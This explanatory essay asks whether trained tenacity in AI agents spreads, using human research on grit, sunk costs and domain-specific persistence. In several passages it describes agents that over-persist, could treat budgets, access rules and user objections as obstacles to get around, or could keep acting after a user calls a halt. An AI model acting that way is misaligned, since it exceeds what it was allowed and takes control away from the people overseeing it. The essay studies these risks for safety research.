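# Human Grit, Persistence and Sunk Costs as Guides to Whether AI Agents' Trained Tenacity Spreads

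## What tenacity means and why the human evidence is consulted

To persist on a particular occasion is to keep acting toward a goal after failure, delay or obstacles. Tenacity is a lasting disposition to persist, which an observer can only infer from many occasions. Psychologists have studied both for about a century, in people and in laboratory animals. More recently, developers of artificial intelligence have come to the subject through practical work. They train AI agents, which are language models connected by software to tools such as a command line or a web browser, to keep working until a task is done.

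That training may produce something like tenacity, or it may produce only skill at the tasks in the training set. The difference matters because an agent can persist longer than is useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that often kept trying when it met obstacles that had led earlier models to return to the user. Over-persistence means continuing after the available evidence shows that further effort is not worthwhile or cannot succeed.

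### How developers train an agent to finish

A run starts with a task description. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and budget, executes the action and returns the output, and the model writes its next action. The full record of these steps is called a trajectory. The run ends when the model issues a closing action such as "submit", or when the harness cuts it off at a limit on steps, time or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). At every step, then, an agent chooses between stopping with the closing action and issuing another command.

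Whether the agent or the time limit ended a run can matter as much as when it ended. In one run from *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests. Scoring was all or nothing, so the run earned zero. *SWE-Marathon* classes the run as premature termination because the agent chose to stop before time ran out.

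In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained an open model to repair software bugs. They first had two stronger models attempt each task between three and twelve times. They kept only the successful attempts, dropped the longest of these, and discarded every task that the stronger models always or never solved. They then trained the new model to imitate the remaining attempts.

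The next stage was reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when the attempts containing them score well. The model tried each task four times, with at most 150 turns per attempt, and an attempt got a reward of 1 if its patch passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. Each attempt's weight in the update was its reward minus the average reward of the other three. If one attempt in four succeeded, its steps got a weight of +1 and the steps of each failure got −1/3. If all four failed, every weight was zero and the model learned nothing from the task.

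This scheme does not reward giving up at the right moment. A run that correctly reports at turn ten that the bug is unfixable scores 0, the same as a run that fails after 150 aimless turns. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) argues that a reward given only at the end, with no penalty for length, may reinforce any policy that preserves a chance of success, however many steps it wastes. That argument rests on the form of the reward, and the measurements are harder to interpret. Turns per run rose during reinforcement learning in *SWE-Master*, but Song and colleagues take this as a sign of more thorough exploration and checking, and they may well be right.

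Developers do correct for the worst overruns. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of the *SWE-Master* runs hit a limit without submitting anything, often while the model wrote and rewrote its own tests. In 24.3% of those runs, the model had already fixed the bug. The researchers then had the harness submit whatever existed at the cutoff, for half the reward, and showed the agent after each turn how many steps remained. *VerlTool* (2025) gives a run that times out a score of zero but also leaves it out of the training update, so the zero does not discourage overrunning.

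Training can also make an agent stop earlier. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that a web-browsing agent trained on short episodes of one or two elementary operations quit early on longer tasks. Its median run fell from 40 steps to 8 on one set of web tasks and from 100 to 14 on another. After the same training without the final "done" step of each episode, the median run used the whole 40-action budget.

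Instructions given after training also affect when an agent stops. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* gives developers one passage that tells the agent to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" and another that caps a search at two tool calls. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* recommends the persistence passage for a model that defers to the user too much. OpenAI's newer *Using GPT-6.2* still tells the model to persist until the task is complete, but it lists grounds for stopping to ask: a significant change of scope, a concrete block, a decision that belongs to the user, or an irreversible or destructive action. If a few sentences can lengthen or shorten a run, one long run is weak evidence of tenacity. A claim about disposition needs comparisons between runs with the same instructions and budget.

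### When stopping is right

Whether persistence is good depends on the odds. Suppose solving a task is worth 10 and each attempt costs 1. The task has a 0.5 chance of being solvable, and if it is, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. The first attempt has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5, which is more than it costs.

Suppose the first attempt fails. An attempt fails with probability 0.7 if the task is solvable and always fails if it isn't, so the chance that the task is solvable drops to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 0.41. A second attempt is worth 1.24, so the agent should continue. If that fails too, the chance drops to 0.245 / 0.745, or about 0.33, and a third attempt is worth 0.99, so the agent should stop.

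The general rule is to go on while the expected gain from continuing exceeds the expected cost. The two units already spent don't enter the calculation, and past attempts count only as evidence about the next one. In this example the agent need only look one attempt ahead, because each failure makes the next attempt less promising. In real work, a failed attempt may show where the bug lies and so raise the odds of success, and then the comparison has to cover a whole plan of further steps. If the agent learns that it lacks permission to change the file, the chance of success without help falls to nearly zero after a single step. For this reason, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, count over-persistence from the point at which the agent's own tool output shows that only outside help can restore progress.

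Small changes to the example reproduce the incentives of training. In the original example, an agent that allows itself up to two attempts gains 0.70 on average, and one that allows itself up to ten loses 1.76. If attempts cost nothing, as when the reward depends only on passing tests, the ten-attempt policy does better, since any chance of success is worth taking. Quitting is also never right if attempts keep their cost but every task is solvable, which is roughly true of a training set after developers discard the tasks that nobody solved. Failure is then no evidence that a task is hopeless, and every attempt is worth 3. A policy that is optimal under either change will persist too long when half the tasks are hopeless and computing time costs money. Whether real agents learn such a policy is an empirical question.

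People over-persist too, even in a game where switching is free. Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues, in *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, recruited 3,632 people online and gave each of them 100 presses on buttons that earned a point with some unknown probability. Players could swap the current button for a new one at any time but could never go back. The best strategy can be calculated exactly. It is to stay with a button that has never failed and to leave one as soon as its failures equal or outnumber its successes. For any other button, the choice depends on how many presses remain. A button with nine successes and one failure is worth leaving only if at least 1,385 presses are left, and one with nine successes and eight failures only if at least two are.

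Players roughly followed this strategy. They almost never left a button that had not failed, and they settled on one after trying a handful. But when a button had two more failures than successes, they stayed with it about half the time, while the best strategy is always to leave. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers excluded anyone who stayed with a button until its failures outnumbered its successes by 20 or more. Optimism, attachment to presses already made and neglect of the alternatives could each explain the result, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

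### Persistence apart from ability, effort and unlimited wanting

An agent may solve more hard tasks only because it is more capable, and it may work longer only because it is stuck. In the web-browsing experiment, removing the "done" step made agents work much longer with little change in their success rate. The median run rose from 9 steps to 40 on one set of tasks and from 8 to 40 on another. Success rates were 34.4% against 39.2% on the first set and 22.5% against 20.3% on the second, differences well within chance.

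In people, persistence and ability are harder to separate. In *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance*, Cheyette and Piantadosi (2024) gave 300 people a standard test of visual reasoning puzzles and timed every answer. For each person, they estimated how steeply time per puzzle rose as the puzzles got harder. This slope had a correlation of 0.65 with total score, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means the two don't rise and fall together. It therefore predicted 42% of the differences in scores (the variance explained, which is the square of the correlation). The top quarter of scorers spent about three times as long on the hard puzzles as the bottom quarter.

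Cheyette and Piantadosi conclude that IQ tests partly measure willingness to keep at a hard item. But causation could also run the other way, since a person who can see a way into a puzzle has more reason to stay with it. Experiments on incentives are less open to this problem. Researchers usually report the results as a standardized effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. In earlier studies that Cheyette and Piantadosi replot, paying people for good performance raised IQ scores by an effect size of about 1 in the best cases, or roughly 15 points. The money presumably changed how hard people tried rather than their ability.

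Effort is the intensity of work at a given moment, while persistence concerns whether work continues. A runner can sprint and then quit, or jog slowly for hours. *Disordered Decision Making*, a review of apathy and impulsivity in Huntington's disease, discusses vigor alongside the decision to continue, and ties both to a person's estimate of what else the environment offers. For agents, the nearest equivalent to effort is the amount of reasoning per step, but the controls do not neatly separate effort from persistence. The reasoning setting on GPT-5 affects both how hard the model thinks and how readily it calls tools.

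Someone can be persistent and still want an outcome only within limits. A person can work at a crossword all afternoon and put it down when the phone rings. An agent with unlimited attachment to an outcome would treat the budget, the access rules and the user's objections as further obstacles to get around. The two kinds of agent look identical until a run meets one of those limits, so success on long tasks doesn't show which kind an agent is. Writers on AI safety disagree about how closely persistence is linked to unlimited pursuit. Some hold that long tasks require steering around unforeseen obstacles of every kind, which already comes close to unlimited pursuit. Others reply that an agent can score well on long tasks while pursuing only the task it was given.

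### Four kinds of spread

Psychologists call it transfer when a change learned on one task appears on another, near transfer if the tasks are alike and far transfer if they are not. For agents, we also need to consider transfer across goals and instructions, because the worrying cases involve these as well as tasks. The table uses an agent trained on software repair as an example.

| Spread to | What it would look like | What a test has to find |
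|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the same kind | Longer work on bugs in an unfamiliar code base | More persistence on unseen repairs, with instructions and budget fixed |
| Other domains | Longer searching in a web research task | More persistence where the tools and the signs of progress differ |
| Goals nobody assigned | Repeated attempts to gain access that the task does not require | Persistence toward an outcome absent from the instructions |
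| Continuing against an instruction to stop | More commands after the user calls a halt | Refusal of a clear stop that the agent obeyed before training |

Evidence for one row is not evidence for the next. In *Back to Basics*, early quitting carried over from short web exercises to longer web tasks. That result belongs in the top row and doesn't show whether the habit spreads to other domains, such as programming. An agent might persist more in every domain and still have no goals beyond the ones users give it. Whether it obeys a stop instruction is a separate question. In the training that Song and colleagues describe, a run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit, and no user interrupts it, so the training never directly rewards or punishes the response to an interruption. The training might still weaken obedience indirectly, and finding out would require a test that includes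 an interruption.

The rows also aren't stages that an agent must pass through in order. An agent could ignore a stop instruction in the middle of a repair because of a narrow habit of finishing repairs, without being tenacious anywhere else.

### Two rival predictions

Training agents to complete tasks may build a general disposition to persist. If so, persistence would rise together across tasks that share little except difficulty, and the agents that persist longest in one domain would tend to persist longest in others. Training may instead build many local habits, such as editing the code and rerunning the tests after a test fails. Persistence would then rise where familiar cues appear and stay the same, or even fall, elsewhere. The web-browsing result fits both possibilities because the new tasks resembled the old ones.

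Partial spread is likely, so its size matters as much as whether it occurs. Habits learned on enough different tasks could cover most of the situations an agent meets, which would make them hard to distinguish from a single disposition by observing the agent's behavior. The two explanations would still imply different behavior in a situation unlike anything in training.

The human evidence is relevant because psychologists have tested the same pair of hypotheses about people, using control groups, follow-ups and attempts at transfer. Reinforcement learning also shares a basic principle with the conditioning of animals and people, that reward strengthens the behavior that led to it. And language models learn first from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human patterns of carrying on and giving up.

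Neither reason for consulting the human evidence is secure. An agent does not tire or get bored, and although effort always has some downside for a person, it has none for an agent whose reward ignores the number of steps. The human experiments can therefore suggest which kinds of spread to expect and roughly how large they might be, but each suggestion has to be tested on agents.

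## Grit as a measured trait

If tenacity is a lasting disposition, people should differ in it, and psychologists should be able to measure the differences. The best-known attempt measures grit, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues Peterson, Matthews and Kelly defined in *Grit* (2007) as "perseverance and passion for long-term goals". Grit is narrower than persistence, since ten more minutes on a puzzle can count as persistence, while grit concerns goals that take months or years. Grit also requires the goal to stay the same. A student who works hard at a new subject every term perseveres, but she lacks the constancy that Duckworth and her colleagues meant by passion.

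### The questionnaire

Researchers usually measure grit by asking people to describe themselves. The original scale had 12 statements, six about perseverance of effort and six about consistency of interests. *Measuring Grit*, a validation of a German version, reports that answers did not fit this two-part pattern very well. In 2009 Duckworth and Quinn therefore cut two statements from each part to make the 8-item Short Grit Scale.

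People rate each statement from 1 (not like me at all) to 5 (very much like me). *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Grit Scale-Short (Grit-S)* (Rumbold, Dunn and Olusoga, 2022) gives "I am a hard worker" as an example of a perseverance statement. The consistency statements describe a lack of consistency, such as often dropping one goal for another, so researchers reverse those ratings and count a 5 as a 1.

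People with the same overall score can be quite different. Suppose Ana averages 4.5 on perseverance and 2.5 on consistency, while Ben averages 3.5 on both. Each gets a grit score of 3.5, although Ana works very hard but keeps changing projects and Ben is middling on both measures. Combining the parts makes sense only if one trait lies behind them. Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms tested that idea in *Much ado about grit* (2017), a meta-analysis pooling the results of earlier studies. They could not confirm it, and they found that perseverance predicted outcomes significantly better than consistency did. Duckworth has said she is thinking about revising the questions on passion.

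### How much grit predicts

The 2007 paper covered six samples. Duckworth and her colleagues compared grit with educational attainment in two samples of adults (1,545 and 690 people), grades among 138 Ivy League undergraduates, retention in two classes of West Point cadets (1,218 and 1,308 people), and final ranking among 175 National Spelling Bee contestants. On average, grit accounted for 4% of the variance in success, and it still helped to predict success after the researchers controlled for IQ and other personality traits.

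A share of 4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. If grit and success both follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half for grit has about a 56% chance of being in the upper half for success, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

According to Iowa State University (2016), a paper on West Point cadets stated that those with above-average grit were 99% more likely to finish basic training than those with average grit. Credé recalculated the figure as about 3%, because the paper had treated odds as probabilities. Suppose 94 of every 100 cadets with average grit finish, so that the odds of finishing are 94 to 6, or 15.7 to 1. Odds 99% higher are about 31 to 1, which means that 97 of every 100 finish. The chance of finishing rises by only about 3%, but the number who drop out halves, so the effect isn't trivial.

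Duckworth told *The New York Times* that her measure beat IQ, SAT scores and physical fitness at predicting who would succeed in some situations. Credé disputed this in *Much Ado About Grit?*, an interview with Aldeman, using figures from a 2014 paper that Duckworth co-wrote. Among 677 soldiers in a selection course for Army special operations, fitness explained five times as much of the variance in completion as grit did, and IQ explained three times as much. Among almost 5,000 students in Chicago's public schools, test scores explained about twice as much of the variance in who stayed as grit did.

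The comparison with IQ also depends on who is in the sample. When a university admits students by test score, the scores of those admitted vary too little to predict much, so grit looks better by comparison. In a large representative sample of Americans, intelligence contributed 48 to 90 times as much as grit to educational success and 13 times as much to success in the job market, according to the 2020 analysis described in Nautilus' *The Weak Case for Grit*. This does not invalidate the results from selected groups, which may still be useful to an academy that has already chosen its cadets by test score and wants to know which of them will leave.

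### The overlap with conscientiousness

Conscientiousness, one of the broad traits in the popular "Big Five" model of personality, covers self-discipline, dutifulness and striving for achievement. Duckworth and her colleagues reported in 2007 that grit correlated highly with it. In 2017, Credé, Tynan and Harms combined 584 results from 88 independent samples, 66,807 people in all. They found that grit correlated only moderately with performance and with staying on in a course or job, but very strongly with conscientiousness. Credé told Iowa State University that many of the statements on grit and conscientiousness questionnaires are almost word for word the same, and he called grit a relabeling of a trait that psychologists had known for over 50 years.

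The German validation illustrates how such an overlap affects prediction. Among 173 students at a university in northern Germany, grit alone predicted 5% of the variance in school-leaving grades. Adding conscientiousness left the share at 5%, and neither trait had a statistically significant effect of its own. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a small separate effect of grit.

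Comparing twins is another way to test whether grit and conscientiousness are the same trait. Identical twins are genetically more alike than fraternal twins, so researchers can compare the two kinds to estimate how much of the variation in a trait comes from genetic differences. Among British twins, genetic differences accounted for an estimated 37% of the variation in perseverance and 20% in consistency, and there was no evidence that growing up in the same home made twins more alike in grit. Perseverance had a correlation of 0.53 with conscientiousness, and the genetic influences on the two had a correlation of 0.86, so largely the same genetic differences affect both. Personality, mainly conscientiousness, predicted about 6% of the variance in national exam grades at the end of compulsory schooling, and grit added little to that. These estimates describe differences among people under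 existing conditions, so they don't show how far training could change a person's grit.

Nautilus reports that Duckworth replied to the meta-analysis by saying she would rather think of grit as "a member of the conscientiousness family" with predictive power of its own. The meta-analysis partly supports her, since perseverance of effort still explained some of the variance in academic performance after Credé and his colleagues controlled for conscientiousness. But the supported part of grit is narrower than the trait defined in 2007, because it is close to ordinary persistence and doesn't include years of devotion to one goal.

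### When grit costs money

Persistence usually helps people get good grades and graduate. To see whether gritty people also persist when they shouldn't, researchers have set up tasks in which carrying on leaves them worse off.

USC's *If the going gets tough, when should the tough give up?* (2015) reports three such experiments by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch, Lin Cheng and Stacy Marsella. In one, 426 undergraduates had 20 minutes to solve as many anagrams as they could, and each solution improved their chances in a lottery with $100 prizes. The students did not know that some of the anagrams had no solution. The best strategy was to skip the hard ones, but students with higher grit scores were drawn to them, got stuck and often passed up chances to win. In another experiment, the researchers rigged a competitive computer game so that some players led early and then fell behind, while others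 did the reverse. Grittier players put in more effort when they were losing.

The anagrams are imperfect evidence of over-persistence. A student who doesn't know that a puzzle is unsolvable can judge only by her failure to solve it, and a hard puzzle would produce the same failure. She could still see that the puzzle she was stuck on was taking time from easier ones.

Alaoui and Fons-Rosen (2017), in *Know when to fold ’em*, removed this ambiguity with a simplified roulette wheel, on which neither skill nor effort can improve the odds. Before playing, each of 138 people defined the right time to stop by stating how far they would let a stake of 2,000 tokens, worth 20 euros, fall or rise. Overplaying meant losing more than the limit they had set. At least 30% of the players did so, and overplaying had a correlation of 0.29 with grit.

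Alaoui and Fons-Rosen suspected that only part of the questionnaire was responsible, so they regrouped its statements. They called one group "tenacity". The table calls it "not letting go" because "tenacity" has a broader meaning in the rest of the discussion.

| Statement, in short | Part of the original scale | Regrouped under |
|---|---|---|
| Setbacks don't discourage me | Perseverance | Not letting go |
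| I finish what I begin | Perseverance | Not letting go |
| I am diligent | Perseverance | Diligence |
| I work hard | Perseverance | Diligence |
| New projects distract me from old ones (reversed) | Consistency | Not letting go |
| I get obsessed with a project, then lose interest (reversed) | Consistency | Not letting go |
| I set a goal, then switch to another (reversed) | Consistency | Not letting go |
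| I struggle to stay focused on projects lasting months (reversed) | Consistency | Diligence |

When they entered both groups of statements in one calculation, the coefficient was 0.30 for not letting go and −0.03 for diligence, each with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 0.07. Diligence therefore had no detectable effect of its own. The pattern held for men and women separately, and for people with technical and non-technical degrees. Together, the two groups of statements accounted for 11% of the variation in overplaying, so most of it had other causes.

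Alaoui and Fons-Rosen explain the result with a simple model. When a player is behind, stopping sometimes makes her feel she has failed, and this happens more often to people who hate to let go. Suppose another spin loses one token on average and quitting now feels as bad as losing three. The player spins again, even though her plan, made before she had that feeling, was to stop. The published version, *Know when to fold'em* (2021), also reports that grittier people were more likely to overplay.

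Outside the laboratory, the statements about not letting go predicted mathematics scores in a large survey of American schools. But in an online survey of about 4,000 people, they had no detectable relation to education once Alaoui and Fons-Rosen accounted for country and background, although diligence was still related to education.

By contrast, Jannati's *Grit, Loss Aversion, and Investor Behavior* found in an investing experiment that grit made people more willing to sell losing investments, and that gritty investors accumulated about 7% more wealth than control participants. The two findings may be compatible. An investor who wants to build wealth can abandon a bad investment to serve that goal, whereas a losing roulette player has little to pursue except winning the money back. On this view, grit leads to over-persistence when a person is attached to the current attempt rather than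 the larger goal. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the emphasis on long-term goals in Duckworth's definition.

### What self-description can establish

One advantage of a questionnaire over a laboratory task is that someone rating whether they finish what they begin can draw on years of experience, which a 20-minute session cannot sample. The scores predict some later outcomes, so they contain some information about a disposition.

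Credé told Aldeman that people like to think of themselves as determined, and that some don't know themselves well enough to answer grit questions accurately. People also judge themselves against those around them. A cadet surrounded by exceptionally hard workers may give herself a 3 for effort she would rate a 5 elsewhere. Psychologists call this reference bias. In *Large Studies Reveal How Reference Bias Limits Policy Applications of Self-Report Measures*, Lira, O'Brien, Duckworth and colleagues (2022) describe it as a limit on using such scores in policy. The wording of the questions matters as well. Rumbold and colleagues predicted some outcomes better when they asked student-athletes specifically about their studies or their sport.

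A high grit score does not distinguish useful persistence from wasteful persistence. Someone who finishes only worthwhile projects and someone who also finishes hopeless ones can both say they finish what they begin. A correlation between grit scores and success also does not show which causes the other, because succeeding may lead people to describe themselves as persistent.

These problems are worse for an AI agent. A language model can fill in the grit questionnaire, but it usually has no record of its earlier runs to consult. Its ratings come from the human writing it learned from, its later training and the prompt. Much of that writing praises perseverance, so a model might give itself a 5 for being undeterred by setbacks and still submit its work after the first failed test. The ratings could also be accurate, if the same training shaped both the self-description and the behavior. To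 find out, developers would have to compare the ratings with actual runs. Those runs would need neutral instructions, since prompted persistence may disappear when the prompt changes.

Researchers could adapt the roulette design to agents. Before a run, they would ask the agent how many failed attempts it would accept before reporting that it was stuck, then count how many it made. An agent that often exceeded its limit, without having learned anything that made success more likely, would be over-persisting by its own standard. The stated limit may be no more reliable than a questionnaire answer, but comparing it with the agent's behavior would reveal any mismatch. Researchers should also run the same tasks without asking for a limit, because stating one may change when the agent stops.

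## Whether persistence is one general trait or many specific ones

Researchers who give a person a single grit score assume that she is about as persistent at home and in sport as she is at work. When Duckworth and Quinn shortened the grit scale in 2009, they treated the pursuit of long-term goals as fairly domain-general, meaning much the same across areas of life, though they allowed that people might be grittier in some settings than in others. If persistence is instead domain-specific, a person's record in one area is little help in predicting how she will behave in another.

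### What would count as evidence

One test is to measure persistence in several areas and see whether the people who persist longest in one also tend to persist longest in the others. Comparing average persistence across areas can't settle the question. Every member of a rowing team may try harder in training than in class, but the rower who trains hardest may also study hardest.

The other test compares questionnaires. Researchers ask people to rate a general statement, such as "I am a hard worker", and then a version tied to one area, such as their studies. They calculate how much of the variance in an outcome from that area the general scale explains, and how much more they can explain by adding the specific scale. Rumbold and colleagues argue that there is little reason to use a specific scale that explains no additional variance. Researchers can also enter the scales in the opposite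 order to find out whether the general scale explains any variance that the specific one doesn't.

### Athletes who are also students

University athletes are useful for both tests because they pursue long-term goals in sport and school at the same time. In *The Domain-Specificity of Grit in Sport and School*, Cormier (2018) gave 251 athletes on a Canadian university's teams three versions of the original 12-item grit scale, one each for life in general, sport and school. Cormier, Dunn and Causgrove Dunn followed this with a journal article in 2019.

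On a 7-point scale, the athletes' perseverance averaged 5.71 in sport, 5.42 in general and 4.92 in school. Cormier counts these gaps as evidence for the domain-specific view, but a general trait could also produce them if nearly everyone cares more about sport. The correlations are more informative. Perseverance in sport and in school correlated at 0.40, so either one predicts 16% of the variance in the other.

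The true correlation could be higher or lower. Random error in the ratings weakens any correlation, and correcting for it would raise the measured one to about 0.5. But the athletes rated nearly identical statements three times in one 20-minute session, and someone who tends to rate herself generously would do so each time, inflating the correlation.

Rumbold and colleagues gave three versions of the short scale to 326 British sport science students who also competed. Perseverance in sport and in academic work correlated at 0.38, very close to the Canadian figure. The table gives the extra variance each scale explained in both studies, beyond what the other scale explained.

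| Outcome | Added by the specific scale | Added by the general scale |
|---|---|---|
| University grades (Cormier) | 20.2% | 0.3%* |
| Very high personal standards in sport (Cormier) | 2.8% | 1.6%* |
| Distress over mistakes in sport (Cormier) | 1.5%* | 0.5%* |
| Emotional exhaustion from studying (Rumbold and colleagues) | 2% | 3% |
| Level of competition in sport (Rumbold and colleagues) | 6% | 0%* |

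*Not statistically significant.

The 20.2% is far larger than any other figure in the table, and part of it may be an artifact. The 190 athletes in that calculation reported their own grades, and a student who knows her grades are good has a reason to call herself a diligent student. The other gains from specific scales are small. Even with sport grit, general grit, sex and year of study combined, Rumbold and colleagues correctly sorted only 63% of the students into higher and lower levels of competition, while guessing the lower level for everyone would have been right for 59%.

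Still, the pattern across areas fits a domain-specific account. In the British sample, perseverance in sport correlated 0.23 with level of competition, while academic perseverance correlated 0.00. Exhaustion from studying correlated −0.26 with academic perseverance and −0.06 with perseverance in sport. However, the general scale added 3% to the prediction of exhaustion, almost entirely through its statements about consistency of interests, so the specific scale had not captured everything that predicts exhaustion.

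The statement closest to persistence after failure, "Setbacks don't discourage me", fitted poorly with the other perseverance statements in both samples, and Rumbold and colleagues dropped it from all three versions. The remaining statements concern hard work, diligence and finishing things, so these studies measure industriousness more than how people respond to failure.

### How narrow the areas are

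If specific scales predict better than general ones, even narrower scales might predict better still. The third study in *Measuring Grit* tested this with 271 pupils aged about 13 at an academic secondary school in northern Germany. The pupils rated their grit in general and in school, and their perseverance in mathematics and in German. Grit in school correlated at 0.31 with average grades, and general grit did not significantly predict grades once the researchers accounted for grit in school.

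But the scales for single subjects did worse than the scale for school as a whole. Perseverance in mathematics had a correlation of only 0.17 with the mathematics grade, and it added nothing significant once the researchers included school grit. They suspect this is because they asked about perseverance in each subject but not consistency of interests, the other half of the scale. Another possibility is that 13-year-olds treat school as a single area because the same homework routine serves every subject. If so, persistence is specific to moderately broad areas, and people group together tasks that call for the same habits.

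Language learning is another such area. In *New wine in new bottles*, Botes, Azari Noughabi and colleagues studied 182 people taking English courses at private institutes in Iran. General grit and grit in language learning correlated at 0.43. The researchers then used both, along with conscientiousness and a test of cognitive ability, to predict four outcomes. Language grit significantly predicted all four, but general grit did not significantly predict any of them.

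Two of those outcomes were motivation and engagement, which the learners also rated themselves. A person who agrees that she has lost interest in English is unlikely to say that she would like to spend lots of time learning it, so the scales partly measure the same thing. The final course grade is a better test. It correlated at 0.27 with language grit and 0.04 with general grit, although all four predictors together explained only 11% of its variance. Botes and colleagues add that their sample may have been too small to detect a weak effect of general grit.

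### When researchers time the behavior

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing themselves, and that alone may give the specific scales an advantage. "In mathematics I am diligent" is easier to answer accurately than "I am diligent" because people don't have to decide which part of their lives to think about. The specific scales could therefore predict better because their questions are clearer, even if persistence is one general trait.

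*Domain-general and math-specific self-perceptions of perseverance as predictors of behavioral math persistence* (Miele, Browman and colleagues, 2020) compared people's ratings of their own perseverance with their behavior. In the first study, 137 American students rated their perseverance in general and on hard mathematics problems. About two weeks later, they worked on two problems, one extremely hard and the other impossible. They could give up on a problem at any time but could not return to it, and the computer moved them on after 16 minutes, a limit they didn't know about. Some gave up after about 20 seconds, and others used the full 16 minutes.

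In the other two studies, 156 American and 91 Russian students spent five minutes on 12 difficult visual puzzles, which the researchers presented as mathematical reasoning. The students could then continue with the puzzles or switch to an unrelated verbal test, and they rated how strongly they preferred one option over the other. About 57% of the Americans and 30% of the Russians chose to continue.

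| Measure of persistence | Correlation with general perseverance | Correlation with mathematics perseverance |
|---|---|---|
| Time on two problems, United States | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Preference for continuing, United States | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Preference for continuing, Russia | 0.06 | 0.25 |

None of the correlations with general perseverance differed significantly from zero. Their average, weighted by sample size, is −0.02, and the combined sample is large enough that a true correlation much above 0.1 is unlikely. The correlations with mathematics perseverance are modest but consistent. For the simple choice between continuing and switching, the Russian correlation was lower (0.12) and not significant.

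There are reasons for caution. Miele and colleagues devised the comparison after collecting the data for projects with other aims. Some of the mathematics statements, such as those about being able to do problems that take a long time, concern ability as much as persistence, so the scale may partly measure confidence. And in the first study, some students stopped because they wrongly believed they had solved a problem.

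Earlier experiments had linked grit to persistence on easier mathematics. In one, teenagers could do one-digit subtraction or play a game. Miele and colleagues suggest that such tasks test resistance to boredom, which may be general, while hard problems test whether people see themselves as people who can work through hard mathematics. If so, how general persistence looks will depend on whether the obstacle is boredom or difficulty. The suggestion is plausible, but the earlier studies also used the whole grit scale rather than only its perseverance half, which could account for some of the difference in results.

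### An older version of the dispute

Psychologists argued over whether traits are general or specific long before anyone measured grit. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child who cheated on one test was only slightly more likely to cheat on another, with a correlation between tests of typically about 0.2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was largely a collection of specific habits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel extended the criticism to personality traits in general. He argued that correlations between trait questionnaires and behavior rarely exceeded about 0.3, and that situations mattered more than psychologists had supposed.

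Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that psychologists had been relying too much on single acts. One act depends on mood, luck and the situation, much as a student's answer to one exam question depends on what they happened to revise. Epstein had people record their feelings and behavior every day. One day's record was a poor guide to another's, but averages over many days agreed closely with each other.

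If scores on any two persistence tasks have a correlation of 0.2, a fifth of the variance in each score could come from a general tendency and the rest from influences specific to that task. When researchers average ten tasks, the general part stays at 0.2 because it is the same in every task. The specific parts are unrelated and mostly cancel out, so their variance falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The general tendency then accounts for 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%, of the variance in the average.

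That figure is the reliability of the ten-task average, which is also its expected correlation with the average of ten other tasks of the same sort. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability for k tasks with an average correlation of r as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.2, five tasks give 0.56, ten give 0.71 and fifty give 0.93. A weak correlation between any two tasks is therefore compatible with a real general tendency.

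Averaging does not prove that persistence is one general trait, because it helps only if the tasks come from different areas. Suppose that two mathematics tasks correlate at 0.4, as do two sports tasks, but a mathematics task and a sports task correlate at only 0.1. Averaging ten tasks in each area gives two scores, each with a reliability of 0.87. But the two scores correlate at just 0.22, and adding more tasks would never raise that above 0.25. Mischel and Philip Peake made a similar objection to Epstein in 1982, using observations of college students. When they averaged repeated observations of one kind of conscientious behavior, they could predict that behavior well, but its correlations with other kinds of conscientious behavior stayed weak.

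The aggregation argument does not explain the general questionnaire's poor results either. If a fifth of the variance on each task came from a general tendency, a scale that measured this tendency well should correlate at about 0.4 with even a single task. Miele and colleagues found a correlation of roughly zero. Either the general scale measures the tendency badly, or persistence on hard mathematics has little to do with that tendency. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to observe the same people on many tasks from several areas, which none of the grit studies described here did.

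### What to expect from agents

Correlations between people do not by themselves show that persistence spreads from one activity to another. People who persist at both sport and study may do so because of their parents or temperament, and coaching them in sport might do nothing for their studying. We can use the human data to predict how training affects agents only if we assume that training changes an agent in roughly the way that people naturally differ from one another.

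Suppose that assumption holds, and training on software repair raises an agent's persistence there by one standard deviation, the usual measure of the spread of scores. With a correlation of 0.2 between tasks, its persistence on an unrelated task should rise by about 0.2 standard deviations, which would be too little to notice in a single run. If run lengths follow a bell curve, the trained agent would outlast the untrained one on the unrelated task about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if training had no effect there.

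With 100 runs from each version of the agent, a difference of this size would usually be lost in the noise, but with 1,000 from each it would be more than four times its standard error. Extreme cases would increase by a larger proportion. If developers count a run as extreme when it lies more than three standard deviations above the old average, the rate would rise from about 1.3 runs in 1,000 to about 2.6. A company that runs an agent millions of times could therefore see many more cases of over-persistence, even if a tester who tried a few new tasks had found no change.

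A thousand runs can show whether an agent's tenacity is general only if the tasks vary. A thousand web searches would give a precise estimate of persistence in web search alone. Developers would need several families of tasks that differ in their tools and in what failure looks like, and would need to measure the agent's persistence in each family before and after training. A similar small rise in every family would suggest a general tendency rather than separate habits.

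## Learned industriousness and the transfer of rewarded effort

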